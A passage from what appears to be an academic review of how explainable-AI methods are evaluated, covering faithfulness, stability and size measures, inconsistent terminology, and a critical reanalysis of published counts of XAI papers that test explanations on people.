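In a stability test, the researcher makes a small change to the input, such as adding £100 to the applicant's income, and compares the two explanations. For feature scores, the researcher might count how many of the top five features stay the same. The researcher also has to check that the model's output has barely changed. Under sensitivity, Schwalbe and Finzel list the opposite requirement, that the explanation should change when the output changes sharply. The two requirements can conflict where a small change in the input has a large effect on the output, as it can near the bank's cut-off.

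Size is the easiest property to measure. Researchers count features, rules or the levels of a decision tree, and for a counterfactual they count the changes or add up their sizes. A size score is useful only alongside a measure of what the explanation covers, because the shortest possible rule list, "refuse everyone", would tell the applicant almost nothing about the network.

### Why a faithful explanation can look wrong

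Nauta and colleagues treat faithfulness and plausibility as separate properties, which they call correctness and coherence. Their example, from Ribeiro and colleagues, is a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A heatmap that highlights the snow looks absurd, but it correctly shows how a bad classifier works. A heatmap that highlights the animal's face would look better but hide the fault.

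*Unifying VXAI*, a review of computed measures by Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), sets out the four possibilities:

| | The explanation is faithful | The explanation is not faithful |
|---|---|---|
| The model reasons well | Looks right | May look wrong |
| The model reasons badly | Looks wrong | May look right |

A heatmap can look reasonable when the model and the explanation are both sound or when both are flawed. It can look strange when only one of them is flawed. Judging by appearance leads to the right conclusion in only one of these four cases, when both are sound. Adebayo and colleagues demonstrated the danger with an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without a trained model. Its output closely resembled the heatmaps from guided backpropagation.

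Some automatic measures have the same weakness because they depend on human judgements. In the pointing game, a heatmap scores a hit if its strongest point falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues used this test but objected to its reliance on these boxes. If a model recognises a car by the road beneath it, a heatmap that highlights the road is correct but scores a miss. Agreement with such annotations shows that an explanation matches people's expectations, even when researchers report it as accuracy. Comparing one explanation method with another does not solve the problem, because both may be wrong.

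Petsiuk and colleagues conclude that keeping people out of the evaluation makes it fairer to the classifier. This is a good argument for testing faithfulness by computer, but it does not apply to testing whether people understand the explanation, which their deletion and insertion scores do not measure.

### Hundreds of measures and no standard

Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduced a computed measure or a variant of one, containing more than 400 measures in all. They merged these into 41 groups of measures that work in similar ways. Keyword searches helped little, because most measures first appear in papers about new explanation methods and have no common vocabulary. Only six of the 362 publications came directly from the database search, which they used mainly to find earlier reviews. They found most of the others by following references.

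The number of references per group varies widely. Comparing explanations with a known or human-annotated answer has 119 references, removing features in order of importance has 75, and size has 51. Eight groups have only one reference each. Faithfulness is the main target, and 18 groups address it fully and three partly. Far more groups apply to feature attribution than to explanations written in ordinary language.

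Few of the measures come with a threshold for a good score, and Dembinsky and colleagues found no agreement on when to use each one. They recommend choosing several measures that suit the explanation and its purpose, and comparing the results with those for simple or random explanations.

Even basic terms differ between surveys:

| Idea | Nauta and colleagues | Schwalbe and Finzel | Dembinsky and colleagues |
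|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation reflects how the model really works | Correctness | Faithfulness or fidelity | Fidelity |
| Similar inputs get similar explanations | Continuity | Stability or robustness | Continuity |
| The explanation is short | Compactness | Architectural complexity | Parsimony |
| The explanation fits people's expectations | Coherence | No separate measure | Plausibility |

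"Fidelity" is the most confusing term. Nauta and colleagues use it to mean agreement between outputs and warn against mistaking it for correctness, while Dembinsky and colleagues use it to mean correctness. A reader who sees a fidelity score of 0.9 has to find out which of the two the researcher calculated.

Researchers also measure different things for different types of explanation. According to Gipiškis and Kurasova, a 2021 review by Zhou and colleagues found that measures for readable models and for explanations by example mostly capture simplicity, while measures for feature attribution mostly concern soundness, or how truthful the explanation is. A rule list and a set of feature scores may therefore both get good results on measures of unrelated qualities.

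Counterfactuals have several specific measures, which can conflict. Stefanowski notes that the closest counterfactual may not be the most realistic, and that researchers who propose new methods usually report better results on the measures they selected. Many methods also search for explanations that do well on the same measures used to evaluate them. Wachter and colleagues' method, for example, searches for a counterfactual close to the original application, so measuring a small distance afterwards shows only that the search worked. Dembinsky and colleagues raise this circularity as a general concern.

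Gipiškis and Kurasova reviewed eleven surveys of evaluation measures from 2021 to 2025 and found three main problems. Papers use the same name for different calculations and different names for the same property. Most measures are computed, although tests on people give more information about practical usefulness. Some measures have been defined but have no code to run them.

Their proposed remedy is an evaluation card, a one-page form that would accompany every new measure. It has four parts:

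- Identity: the measure's name, the properties it is supposed to capture, and which of Doshi-Velez and Kim's levels it belongs to.
- Scope: the models and data it suits, and the assumptions it makes.
- Validation: the available code, evidence that it works, ways to cheat, and known failures.
- Relationships: similar measures, what to do if they disagree, and when not to use this one.

Stating the level should discourage authors from using a purely technical score to draw conclusions about people. But the card does not require a test at any particular level, and it cannot establish what a good explanation is.

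It also has no field for whether a high or low score is better. Gipiškis and Kurasova describe a high score as good in their sample card for the deletion test, but a low score is good for the area measure that Petsiuk and colleagues defined. Someone who compared results from papers using the two conventions could rank the methods backwards.

### Which goals need participants?

The hardest property to compute is context, which is whether an explanation suits its user. Nauta and colleagues consider user studies the natural way to test it and found only two substitutes. One assigns a difficulty to each change that a counterfactual recommends, with infinite difficulty for impossible changes such as getting younger. The other simulates the users. Ribeiro and colleagues, for instance, marked some features as untrustworthy and assumed that users would not want a model to rely on them. Both methods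 depend on a researcher's guesses about people. An applicant may find it harder to wait six months than the researcher assumed, and a real user may overlook the untrustworthy feature.

The computed tests also cannot measure whether an explanation meets goals that depend on people's behaviour, such as understanding, appropriate reliance and contesting a decision. A short rule list may still leave the applicant unable to predict the bank's next decision, and a low deletion area does not measure how loan officers use the scores. Finding faults also depends on people, because even if a correct heatmap highlights the snow, a developer has to notice it and realise that it is a problem.

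Dembinsky and colleagues review only computed measures. They describe scores for brevity and plausibility as useful proxies that cannot replace asking whether an explanation is accessible or helpful in practice.

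## How often do the papers under review test explanations on people?

Roughly one in ten to one in four papers on explanation methods report a test on people. Published figures vary much more widely, from 0.7% to well over half, because reviewers collected different papers and counted different things as tests. Later papers also changed the meaning of some figures when repeating them.

### Counts from 2017 to 2021

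*Explainable AI* (Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, 2017) reports one of the earliest counts, made for a workshop on the subject. The count started with the 23 papers on the workshop's reading list, which researchers in the field had suggested, and excluded nine: a review of cognitive science, five papers judged off topic, and three reviews or position papers with nothing to test. Four of the remaining 14 (29%) had an evaluation based on human behaviour, including the paper on LIME and van Lent and colleagues' paper on the Army training game, as did one of the off-topic papers.

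Miller and colleagues called their survey illustrative and concluded that experiments on people were rare. They considered computed measures a valid way to evaluate methods, especially early in development, so they did not ask for an experiment on people in every paper.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) wrongly state in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* that the 23 papers in the 2017 survey appeared at the workshop and that none included any empirical testing. The papers were suggested reading, some more than ten years old, and the survey's appendix marks five of them as tested with data on human behaviour.

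A figure of 5% is also still in circulation. It comes from Adadi and Berrada's survey of 381 papers, *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*, and later authors disagree about what it measures:

- Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, give it as the share of papers that evaluated interpretability.
- Nauta and colleagues give it as the share that evaluated their method and quantified its relevance.
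- *An Overview of the Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)* (2024) gives it as the share with an empirical evaluation, a term it uses for studies of users.
- Stefanowski, who took it from another review in 2026, gives it as the share that explicitly focused on a deeper evaluation.

A paper that reports only a deletion score could fit the first two descriptions but not the third. The 5% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of papers that tested explanations on people, and it describes the field as of 2018.

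In *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support* (2020, first published in 2017), Nunes and Jannach studied systems that give advice, from medical expert systems to film recommenders. They found 1,209 papers and kept 217, of which 190 introduced an explanation technique or a tool with explanations. Only 40 of the 190 (21%) had any evaluation beyond a toy example. The share rose from zero in the 1980s to 36% in the 2010s, so the overall figure doesn't reflect recent practice. The share was also higher for papers on techniques (35%) than for papers on tools (6%), which often had another contribution to evaluate.

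Later papers correctly cite the 21% as evidence that researchers rarely evaluate explanations, but the figure covers every kind of evaluation. User studies made up 52% of the evaluations, so about 11% of the 190 papers tested their explanations on people. Nunes and Jannach also found 22 papers whose main purpose was to evaluate explanations, all of which ran user studies.

The highest rate of testing on people comes from research on robots and software agents. In *Explainable Agents and Robots*, Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues (2019) found that a considerable portion of the papers were conceptual, had no evaluation or used relatively simple scenarios. According to *An Overview of the Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)*, 32% had no evaluation, 59% had only an informal user study, and 9% had a thorough evaluation using well-defined metrics. A high rate is plausible because in nearly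 all the papers a robot or agent explains its behaviour to a human user. But most of these studies were informal, and a stricter reviewer might not have counted them.

Wells and Bednarz (2021) reviewed 25 papers on explanations for reinforcement learning. Suh and colleagues report that 17 of them had no user testing, which leaves eight (32%) that had some.

Keane and colleagues examined 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, 100 of which introduced a method. They found user studies in 36 of the 117 (31%). Many of these studies tested counterfactuals in general, often against no explanation. Only 25 papers tested the method they introduced. The abstract says that 21% of the methods had been tested on users, but that figure appears to be 25 divided by all 117 papers. The share of the 100 methods is 25%.

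Only seven of the 100 method papers compared one method with another on users. Without such comparisons, the applicant's bank could learn that counterfactuals are better than no explanation, but not which of the 100 methods to use. Keane and colleagues suspected that researchers were adding refinements that no user would notice. They also found that the proportion of papers with user studies was falling as the number of papers grew.

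### One in five at twelve conferences

Nauta and colleagues produced the most informative count of papers that introduce explanation methods. They searched for titles containing words that begin with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret" at twelve leading conferences from 2014 to 2020. The conferences cover AI in general, machine learning, computer vision, language, data mining, the web and information retrieval. The search found 606 papers. Removing workshop papers, tutorials and the like left 494, of which 361 were original work on explaining machine-learning models. Of these, 312 introduced a method, and the figures on evaluation practice come from those 312:

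- 33% had only anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that looked reasonable.
- 58% had a quantitative evaluation.
- 22% had a user study, and 23% of those studies used domain experts.

The last percentage, 23%, is a share of the 22%, which is about 69 of the 312 papers. So about 16 papers, or about 5% of the total, tested their method on domain experts, such as loan officers for a method meant for loan decisions.

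The share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell over the period, and the share with a quantitative evaluation rose slightly. The share with a user study stayed at about 20% each year. Researchers were therefore evaluating their methods more often, but mostly by calculation. In 73 papers, the calculations covered just one of the Co-12 properties, often coherence, the survey's term for plausibility.

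Nauta and colleagues contrast their results with the earlier 5% and 21% and conclude that evaluation had become more extensive, though they acknowledge that their choice of conferences may have influenced this result. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the 21% includes expert systems from the 1980s and the meaning of the 5% is uncertain. The trend within the 312 papers they reviewed is better evidence, since they applied the same rules to papers from every year.

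Two of their choices could make the 22% figure too low for the field as a whole. They read only the main text of each paper, so they would have missed a user study described in an appendix. They also included no conference on human-computer interaction, where such studies are more common. But the figure could also be too high, because leading conferences may expect more evaluation than less selective ones.

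### How 16 papers became 72

*An Overview of the Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)* repeats all four percentages from this review, but presents the last as a share of all the research. Nauta and colleagues wrote that 22% had a user study, "of which 23% evaluated with domain experts". The overview drops the words "of which" and reports that 22% of the research used human subjects and 23% used domain experts. That would mean about 72 papers used domain experts instead of 16, and that more papers tested their methods on experts than on people of any kind, which is impossible.

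Because of this mistake, a reader would conclude that experts had tried almost a quarter of new methods, when the true figure was about one in 20. The review containing the error is a guide to rigorous evaluation with users, so researchers planning such studies are likely to rely on it.

Other errors are smaller. Nauta and colleagues say the papers covered by Nunes and Jannach date from 1990 to 2017, but the review included papers from the 1980s and its search took place in August 2016. Most of these figures appear in introductions, where authors use them to show that evaluation is rare. Authors are unlikely to suspect a wrong figure that supports this point, and those who copy it from another introduction don't see the original denominator.

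### Fewer than 1%?

To get a figure for the whole field, Suh and colleagues worked with a librarian for three months to search Scopus, a database of publications and preprints. They found 18,254 papers on XAI, of which 253 contained terms suggesting that people had taken part in testing. Three people then scored each of the 253. They set aside 16 as off topic and found some form of human study in 128 of the other 237. Those 128 are 0.7% of the 18,254 papers.

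Everything depends on the second part of the search. It looked only in titles and abstracts, and required a word from the first list below to come just before a word from the second:

| First word | Second word |
|---|---|
| human, human-subject, user, end-user | experiment, test, trial, evaluation, validation, feedback, interview |

The search also accepted other endings for "experiment", "evaluation" and "validation", such as "evaluated". But the second list does not contain "study", so the search would not match "user study", probably the most common name for this kind of research. Neither list includes "participants", "survey" or "questionnaire". The search would therefore miss an abstract that mentioned its study only in this sentence: "In a user study with 120 participants, our explanations helped people find more of the model's errors." It would also miss "we evaluated our method with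 30 doctors", as well as any study described only in the body of the paper.

Nobody read the 18,001 papers that failed to match. The 0.7% treats every one of them as having no human study. If p is the proportion of them that did have one, the true rate for the whole set is

(128 + p × 18,001) / 18,254

The rate would be 5.6% if p were 5%, 10.6% if p were 10%, and 20.4% if p were 20%. The search results don't show which value is right. The researchers could have estimated p by reading a random sample of a few hundred unmatched papers.

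So at least 0.7% of the papers had a human study of some kind. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their search may be imprecise, but argue that even a tenfold error would bring the rate to only 7%. They do not explain why the error should be no larger than that. If the unmatched papers resembled those that Nauta and colleagues read, the error would be about thirtyfold.

The denominator also lowers the figure, because Suh and colleagues removed off-topic papers from the 253 but did not screen the full 18,254. The first search accepted any paper with "XAI", or a phrase such as "transparent AI" or "interpretable machine learning", in its title or abstract, so its results could include papers that discuss the ethics of transparency or apply an existing explanation method to a new dataset, as well as papers that introduce methods. Suh and colleagues estimate that removing off-topic papers from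 the full set at the rate found among the 253 would give a figure of about 0.7%. This correction may be too small, because papers that mention user tests in their abstracts are probably more on topic than the rest.

Another count suggests that a broad search can miss many evaluations. *XAI Evaluation Metrics* (2023) began with 6,122 articles on XAI and, after a first screening, found about 884 (14%) that included metrics for evaluating explanations. Nauta and colleagues read papers in full and found quantitative evaluation in 58%. Some of this gap may be real, because the two sets of papers differ. But if screening a large database misses most computed evaluations, it could easily miss most user studies too.

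The keywords also produced false positives, because an abstract can mention user feedback or human evaluation even when no one tested the explanations on people. Of the 237 on-topic papers whose abstracts suggested human involvement, 109 (46%) had no human evaluation. Some compared their explanations with labels that people had provided earlier, some trained a model on data from people, and some claimed that their method was explainable by design and needed no experiment. This is the project's more secure finding, because three people scored each of these papers.

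### 617 papers and a language model

The most recent large count is by Moshkovitz and colleagues. It covers 617 papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2023 and 2024 and from ICLR in 2024 and 2025, the same papers they used for their figures on formal definitions. They searched abstracts by keyword, then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to select the papers presented as mainly about explainability. The model then answered 20 questions about each paper, including whether its authors claimed to have conducted "a user study with real humans".

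It found real user studies in 11% of papers, with similar rates at all six conferences, between 9% and 11%. About another 4% claimed to have simulated a user study. By comparison, 56% claimed to have tested faithfulness, 17% proposed a new evaluation metric, and 77% proposed a new explanation method as their main contribution.

A language model can recognise a user study whatever term the paper uses, which avoids the main weakness of the Scopus search, but it can also make mistakes. The 25 answers that Moshkovitz and colleagues checked by hand were a random sample across all 20 questions, so on average only one or two concerned user studies. Agreement on 22 of them gives a rough idea of the model's general accuracy but almost no information about the accuracy of the 11% figure.

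The 11% is only about 66 papers, so even a low error rate could distort it. If the model wrongly answered yes for one in 20 of the papers without a user study, nearly 30 of the 66 would be mistakes. The model may also have missed some real studies. Checking all 66 papers and a sample of those it rejected would take little work and show whether the 11% is accurate.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also applied the procedure to two 2025 conferences on more applied subjects, CVPR (computer vision) and ACL (language), where the rates of user studies were 19% and 20%. They report 79 relevant papers at CVPR and 108 at ACL, but the percentages do not fit these totals. Nearly all the CVPR figures are multiples of 1/26 and nearly all the ACL figures are multiples of 1/56, so the rates seem to represent 5 of 26 papers and 11 of 56. If so, two more user studies at CVPR would have raised its rate from 19%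 to 27%.

### What people who use explanation methods do

The same team surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, all of whom had used post-hoc methods. The team excluded nine others who had used only inherently interpretable models. Of the 34, 71% worked in academia and 18% in industry, so the results are more informative about researchers than about companies.

When asked how they had evaluated the correctness of the explanations, they could choose several answers:

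| Answer | Share of 34 |
|---|---|
| Compared them with expert knowledge | 44% |
| Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 38% |
| Used a quantitative metric | 35% |
| Conducted a user study | 12% |
| Did not evaluate them, but expected them to be correct | 15% |
| Did not evaluate them, and was unsure | 9% |

Four people make up the 12%. That figure may understate how many tested explanations on users, because the question asked about correctness, which user studies are poorly suited to measure. Someone who had studied whether explanations helped doctors make decisions might have left that answer blank. Comparing an explanation with expert knowledge tests whether it is plausible, but not whether it is faithful to the model.

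Half of the 34 respondents said their explanations were meant for experts in fields other than machine learning, and 29% said theirs were for non-experts. Yet 44% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 44% had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users. Even so, 76% said explanation methods had helped moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people who found the methods useful may have been more willing to answer, and that practitioners in earlier research were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

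### What range do the counts support?

The table lists the counts that can be expressed as the share of papers that tested explanations on people. It leaves out the 5% from 2018, because its meaning is unclear, and the percentages for robots and agents, because most of those studies were informal.

| Count | Denominator | Where the papers came from | How the reviewers detected a test | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
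| Miller and colleagues | 14 research papers | A workshop reading list, 2017 | Reading | 29% |
| Nunes and Jannach | 190 papers with a technique or tool | Four databases, 1980s to 2016 | Reading | About 11% |
| Keane and colleagues | 100 papers with a counterfactual method | Literature up to early 2021 | Reading | 25% |
| Wells and Bednarz | 25 papers on reinforcement learning | Literature up to about 2021 | Reading | 32% |
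| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers with a new method | Twelve conferences, 2014 to 2020 | Reading the main text | 22% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers mentioning XAI | Scopus, about ten years | Word pairs in titles and abstracts, then reading the matches | At least 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 papers on explainability | NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, 2023 to 2025 | Language model | 11% |
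| Moshkovitz and colleagues | Apparently 26 and 56 papers | CVPR and ACL, 2025 | Language model | 19% and 20% |

The largest difference comes from how each count decided whether a paper had tested explanations on people. Every count in which a person or a language model examined each paper gives a rate of at least 11%. The only lower rate comes from a search that counted a paper as having no such test unless its abstract contained particular words. The two highest rates come from sets of 14 and 25 papers, so one or two more studies with people would change them noticeably. Without those two rates, the range is about 10% to 25%.

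The difference between 22% for 2014 to 2020 and 11% for 2023 to 2025 could come from the choice of conferences rather than a decline. CVPR and ACL, two of the twelve conferences that Nauta and colleagues covered, still had rates of about 20% in 2025. The subject has also changed. About 19% of the 617 recent papers were mainly on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a network, often for scientific reasons and with no end user in mind. Establishing a decline would require applying the same rules to the same conferences in both periods.

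The range describes papers, and the proportion of methods ever tested on people could be higher. Any researcher can test LIME or SHAP, for example, but a later test would not change how the papers that introduced them are counted. Nauta and colleagues found 49 papers that applied or evaluated methods without introducing one, and their number rose sharply in 2019 and 2020. None of these counts shows which methods were eventually tested.

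The range also includes studies of any size and quality, with any kind of participant. Stricter counts are much lower. About 5% of the new methods at the twelve conferences were tested with domain experts, and 7% of the counterfactual methods were compared with another method in tests on users.

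## Why do general surveys say so little about testing explanations on people?

General surveys contain little about testing explanations on people, mainly because their authors set out to classify explanation methods. Some authors explicitly exclude users and their tasks, and several large reviews were based on searches of places where user studies are uncommon. There are also arguments of principle against letting people judge explanations, but general surveys seldom rely on them, so they explain little of the gap.

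### How much space do tests on people get?

Page counts are the clearest measure of how much space surveys give each topic. The counts below come from preprints and include figures and tables. "Methods" covers readable models, explanation methods and their properties. A passage counts as being about people if it describes a measure that needs participants.

Schwalbe and Finzel devote 27 pages to their taxonomy. About 20 cover methods, about five cover metrics, and the rest contain an introduction and a full-page diagram. Roughly two of the metrics pages, or 7% of the taxonomy, are about people.

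Schwalbe and Finzel give measures that need participants a fair share of their pages on metrics, but cover them in less detail than methods. They illustrate their categories of method with more than 50 named examples, yet describe no experiment that used any of the 11 participant measures they define. A reader learns what "effectiveness" means, but not how any researcher has tested it or on how many people. The survey does mention one result from lay people in its glossary, where the entry for "comprehensible artificial intelligence" cites work showing that readable programs could help them understand how a system had reached a prediction.

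Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define explainability by its effect on an audience, but their survey has about 17 pages on methods and only half a page on metrics. Two sentences in that half page list what researchers should measure, including users' satisfaction, their mental picture of the model and their reliance on it, and name some techniques.

Chapter headings are a rougher measure of how much other general surveys cover evaluation. The surveys by Lipton, Guidotti and colleagues, and Paterakis and colleagues have no chapter on it. The survey by Gilpin and colleagues has a short one, and one of the four main chapters in the survey by Ali and colleagues is about evaluation.

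Even a review of evaluation can give little space to testing explanations on people. Nauta and colleagues describe 29 computed tests in their main text, with a table several pages long. They discuss the arguments for and against user studies in about a page, and put their overview of how researchers conduct such studies in the supplementary material.

Other reviewers have noticed the same imbalance. *An Overview of the Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)* lists seven surveys that describe computed evaluation well but discuss methods for studying users "only marginally". In *Investigating Human-Centered Perspectives in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 survey of 75 papers, Suffian, Stepin and colleagues write that earlier reviews acknowledge human-centred approaches only briefly. Both groups had an interest in finding this gap, because their own reviews were meant to fill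 it, but the page counts support their claim.

One exception is *XAIR*, the survey of surveys for software developers, which has a part on evaluation by people. Nauta and colleagues list 11 surveys that discuss evaluation as part of a broader review, and four that deal mainly with user studies. Schwalbe and Finzel recommend a short paper by Chromik and Schüßler for its concrete suggestions on designing studies. Newcomers can find this information, but they usually have to know to look beyond the general surveys.

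### Reasons that the authors give

Schwalbe and Finzel call the analysis of use cases an important field but leave it out of their survey. They argue that designers need to know all the properties that methods can have before they can choose the right requirements.

This decision limits what the surveys can say about testing explanations on people. An application-grounded test needs a particular user and a particular task, such as a loan officer looking for the network's mistakes. Without these, a survey can name "improvement of human-AI system performance" as a measure but can't say who should take part or what would count as an improvement. The decision is less of a reason to say little about human-grounded tests, because those use lay participants and simplified tasks.

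For more on use cases, Schwalbe and Finzel refer readers to five other surveys, including those by Guidotti and colleagues and by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues. The Guidotti survey has no chapter on evaluation, and the Barredo Arrieta survey refers readers to two further reviews for ways to measure explanations. None of these three surveys, which are among the best known, has a chapter on experiments with people.

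Barredo Arrieta and colleagues give a different reason. They decline to design a set of metrics because they think the research community should design them together, once it has agreed on a common concept of explainability.

The lack of agreement is a reason to wait before proposing new metrics, but surveys can still describe the existing ones. They already cover methods despite disagreement. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues complain that researchers use "saliency maps", "salient masks", "heatmaps" and "attribution" with no consistency, yet they review these methods at length.

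Measuring what people think is hard, though. According to Gipiškis and Kurasova, a 2021 survey by Mohseni and colleagues found that researchers rarely turn trust, or the accuracy of a user's mental picture, into something they can measure. Another review found no consensus on how to judge whether an explanation is reliable and valid from a human perspective. *An Overview of the Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)* points out that researchers need a set of measurable items, such as the questions in a questionnaire, for most qualities, but can measure task performance directly. For example, they can count how many bad decisions a loan officer catches without first agreeing on a definition of trust.

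Nauta and colleagues say they chose to focus on computed evaluation. They wanted to answer calls for automated, quantifiable measures, and they see the most promise in building such measures into training, so that a model learns to be accurate and explainable at the same time. User studies are poorly suited to this because training a network takes a very large number of small adjustments, and researchers can't run a study after each one. Nauta and colleagues did find two papers that measured how much explanations improved after user feedback, but both papers treated the user as a component of the system.

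This is a good reason for one review to specialise in computed measures, but not for a general survey, which doesn't need to supply targets for training.

### Reasons that the surveys suggest

The reasons suggested in this section for the neglect of human studies are inferences from how the surveys are organised, what their authors had to read and who uses the surveys. Survey authors do not give these reasons themselves.

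The first reason is that most surveys are arranged by type of method. Whether a method is local or needs gradients doesn't depend on who uses it, but the result of an experiment also depends on the participants and their task, so it fits badly into a table with one row per method. Even in a survey of human-centred XAI, Suffian and colleagues sorted their 75 papers with a scheme based on the one by Guidotti and colleagues. Its four dimensions are the paper's main contribution, the type of data, the task the model performs and the type of explanation. None of them records who took part in a study. Reviewers also tend to summarise each other's work in these terms. For example, Paterakis and colleagues describe earlier surveys mostly by the taxonomies those surveys propose.

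*XAIR* and the survey by Ali and colleagues support this explanation, because both have a chapter on evaluation and neither is arranged purely by type of method. But organisation can't be the whole explanation. Schwalbe and Finzel's taxonomy has a branch for metrics that need participants, yet they describe no experiments there.

Readers of surveys may not be asking for evidence from tests on people either. Schwalbe and Finzel rate surveys for beginners, practitioners and researchers, who are all more likely to choose or build explanation methods than to need an explanation of a decision about themselves, such as a refused loan. When Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 users of explanation methods why they had picked a particular one, 53% said that it was easy to implement or well documented, and 47% said that it was popular. Only 29% mentioned rigorous research behind it. A survey with links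 to code is useful to readers who want a method that is easy to implement. The same respondents had used 16 different techniques for feature attribution alone, and Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that users often have to choose without clear guidance. Studies that compare methods by testing them on people could provide some of that guidance, so the lack of demand may partly reflect how little of this evidence surveys have offered.

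General surveys may also say little because they can only report what researchers have done, and only about one in ten to one in four papers on methods test explanations on people. This limited the surveys of 2018 in particular. Suffian and colleagues found only five human-centred papers from that year and six from 2019, with steady growth from 2020. They caution that authors may not yet have been using terms such as "human-centered", so the true numbers were probably higher.

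But the scarcity of user studies explains less about later surveys. Nauta and colleagues found user studies in about 69 of the 312 papers that introduced a method, enough for a substantial chapter, but still moved the details to the supplement. In 2025, Paterakis and colleagues drew on user studies to work out what users need but included no chapter on evaluating explanations.

The reason people mention most readily is the time and expense of user studies, though there is little direct evidence for it. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that machine-learning researchers avoid these studies because they are slower and more expensive, but label this as anecdotal. *An Overview of the Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)* calls them labour-intensive. Time and expense may well explain why researchers run few user studies, but not why surveys neglect the ones that exist, since reading about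 an experiment with 50 doctors takes no longer than reading about a new way to calculate feature scores.

### What the searches were likely to find

A systematic review can include only what its search finds and what its authors add by following references. Of the six searches in the table, the first three were for work on explanation in general, the fourth was for reviews of evaluation, and the last two were for research involving people.

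| Review | Main search terms | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Schwalbe and Finzel | Words for explainable AI with "taxonomy", "framework", "toolbox" or "guide"; then "XAI" and "XAI survey" | Google Scholar |
| Nauta and colleagues | Titles containing words that begin with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret" | Twelve conferences, none devoted to human-computer interaction |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | Abstracts containing "explainable", "interpretable" or the related nouns | Three machine-learning conferences, plus one each on vision and language |
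| Dembinsky and colleagues | Words for explainable AI with "evaluation", "metric" or "quantification", and "survey" or "review" | Scopus, IEEE and ACM |
| *An Overview of the Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)* | Terms such as "user study", "empirical evaluation" and "evaluation metrics" | IEEE, ACM, Scopus and Google Scholar |
| Suffian and colleagues | Words for explainable AI with "human-centered", "user-centered", "framework", "develop" or "generate" | Scopus, Web of Science, ACM and IEEE |

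The choice of conferences probably matters more than the search terms. A title search would miss a paper called "Do loan officers catch more errors when the computer gives its reasons?", but many studies of explanations do have "explanation" in the title. These studies are less likely to appear at machine learning conferences. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that user studies are more common at human-computer interaction conferences, which their survey left out.

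Adding those human-computer interaction conferences would have given Nauta and colleagues more tests on people to describe, because they collected ways of evaluating explanations from all 361 papers in their review, whether or not a paper introduced a method. Nobody has run the same review with and without those conferences, so the number of additional tests is unknown. Their figures on evaluation practice cover only papers that introduce a method, so experiments on existing methods would not have changed those figures.

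Dembinsky and colleagues used the search in the table to find earlier reviews. The word "evaluation" would match a review of user evaluations, but all three of their evaluation terms could miss a review that mentioned only "user studies" or "human-subject experiments". This did little harm to their project, which was about computed measures, but the same terms would be a poor choice for someone studying evaluation as a whole.

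Searching specifically for human studies was also difficult. *An Overview of the Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)* found no consistent vocabulary for a keyword search, so it followed references instead and added new terms along the way. It acknowledges that this search may have missed studies and favoured some over others.

Suffian and colleagues found 327 records, 79 of them from the digital library of the ACM, which publishes many of the main human-computer interaction conferences. They removed 89 duplicates, rejected 156 papers after reading titles and abstracts and 19 more after reading the full text, and added 12 from references and colleagues' suggestions.

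Suffian and colleagues attribute their low initial count, 327 records, to how little research there is on human-centred XAI. But the query they print joins "human-centered", "framework" and "develop" with "or", so it should match any XAI paper whose abstract mentions developing something. There are thousands of those. Suh and colleagues found 18,254 XAI papers in Scopus alone, while this search found 189 there. Suffian and colleagues presumably ran a stricter query than the one they printed, so their count is weak evidence about the amount of research.

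Narrative surveys such as Lipton's, which describes no search, depend on what their authors had already read. Search protocols therefore cannot explain why these surveys include so little about testing explanations on people.

### The case against testing on people

Nauta and colleagues collect the main arguments for evaluating explanations without users. One, made by Herman and separately by Ancona and colleagues, is that participants favour simple explanations that match their expectations. Another is that participants may blame a faithful explanation for the model's mistakes. Leavitt and Morcos therefore want researchers to test specific, falsifiable hypotheses that separate the quality of the explanation from the quality of the model.

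Other arguments concern the studies themselves. Wang and Vasconcelos describe the results as "rarely replicable or even comparable". Many studies recruit through online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, which critics say are largely unregulated and pay poorly. Testing on people is also slow, and Qi and colleagues point out that small changes to a method's settings can produce thousands of different explanations, too many to show to participants.

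Greenberg and Buxton, two human-computer interaction researchers writing about usability tests in general, warn that testing a design too early can kill a creative idea or promote a poor one. A rough prototype may do badly because its display is confusing, even if the idea behind it is good.

Herman proposes that researchers first make explanations as correct and complete as possible, without simplifying them, and then adapt them to how people think, what they prefer and how much they know. Herman expects this to speed up innovation and make evaluation cheaper. Evaluation would still involve people, since researchers would have to check whether the adapted explanations suit them.

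### How strong are these objections?

The objection about simplicity applies mainly to studies that ask participants for their opinion, which Nauta and colleagues themselves distinguish from studies that measure how well people perform a task. In forward simulation, for example, participants predict the model's output, and their predictions can be wrong even if they like the explanation.

A simple but unfaithful explanation could do well on such a test if the cases are too easy. Suppose the rule list agrees with the bank's network on 90% of applications, and each volunteer predicts the network's decision on ten applications chosen at random. On average, the rules will be wrong about one of the ten, and there is a 35% chance (0.9 to the power of 10) that they will be right about all ten. A volunteer who trusted the rules completely could then get a perfect score. The researcher should deliberately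 include cases where the rules and the network disagree, and would need to compare their outputs by computer to find them.

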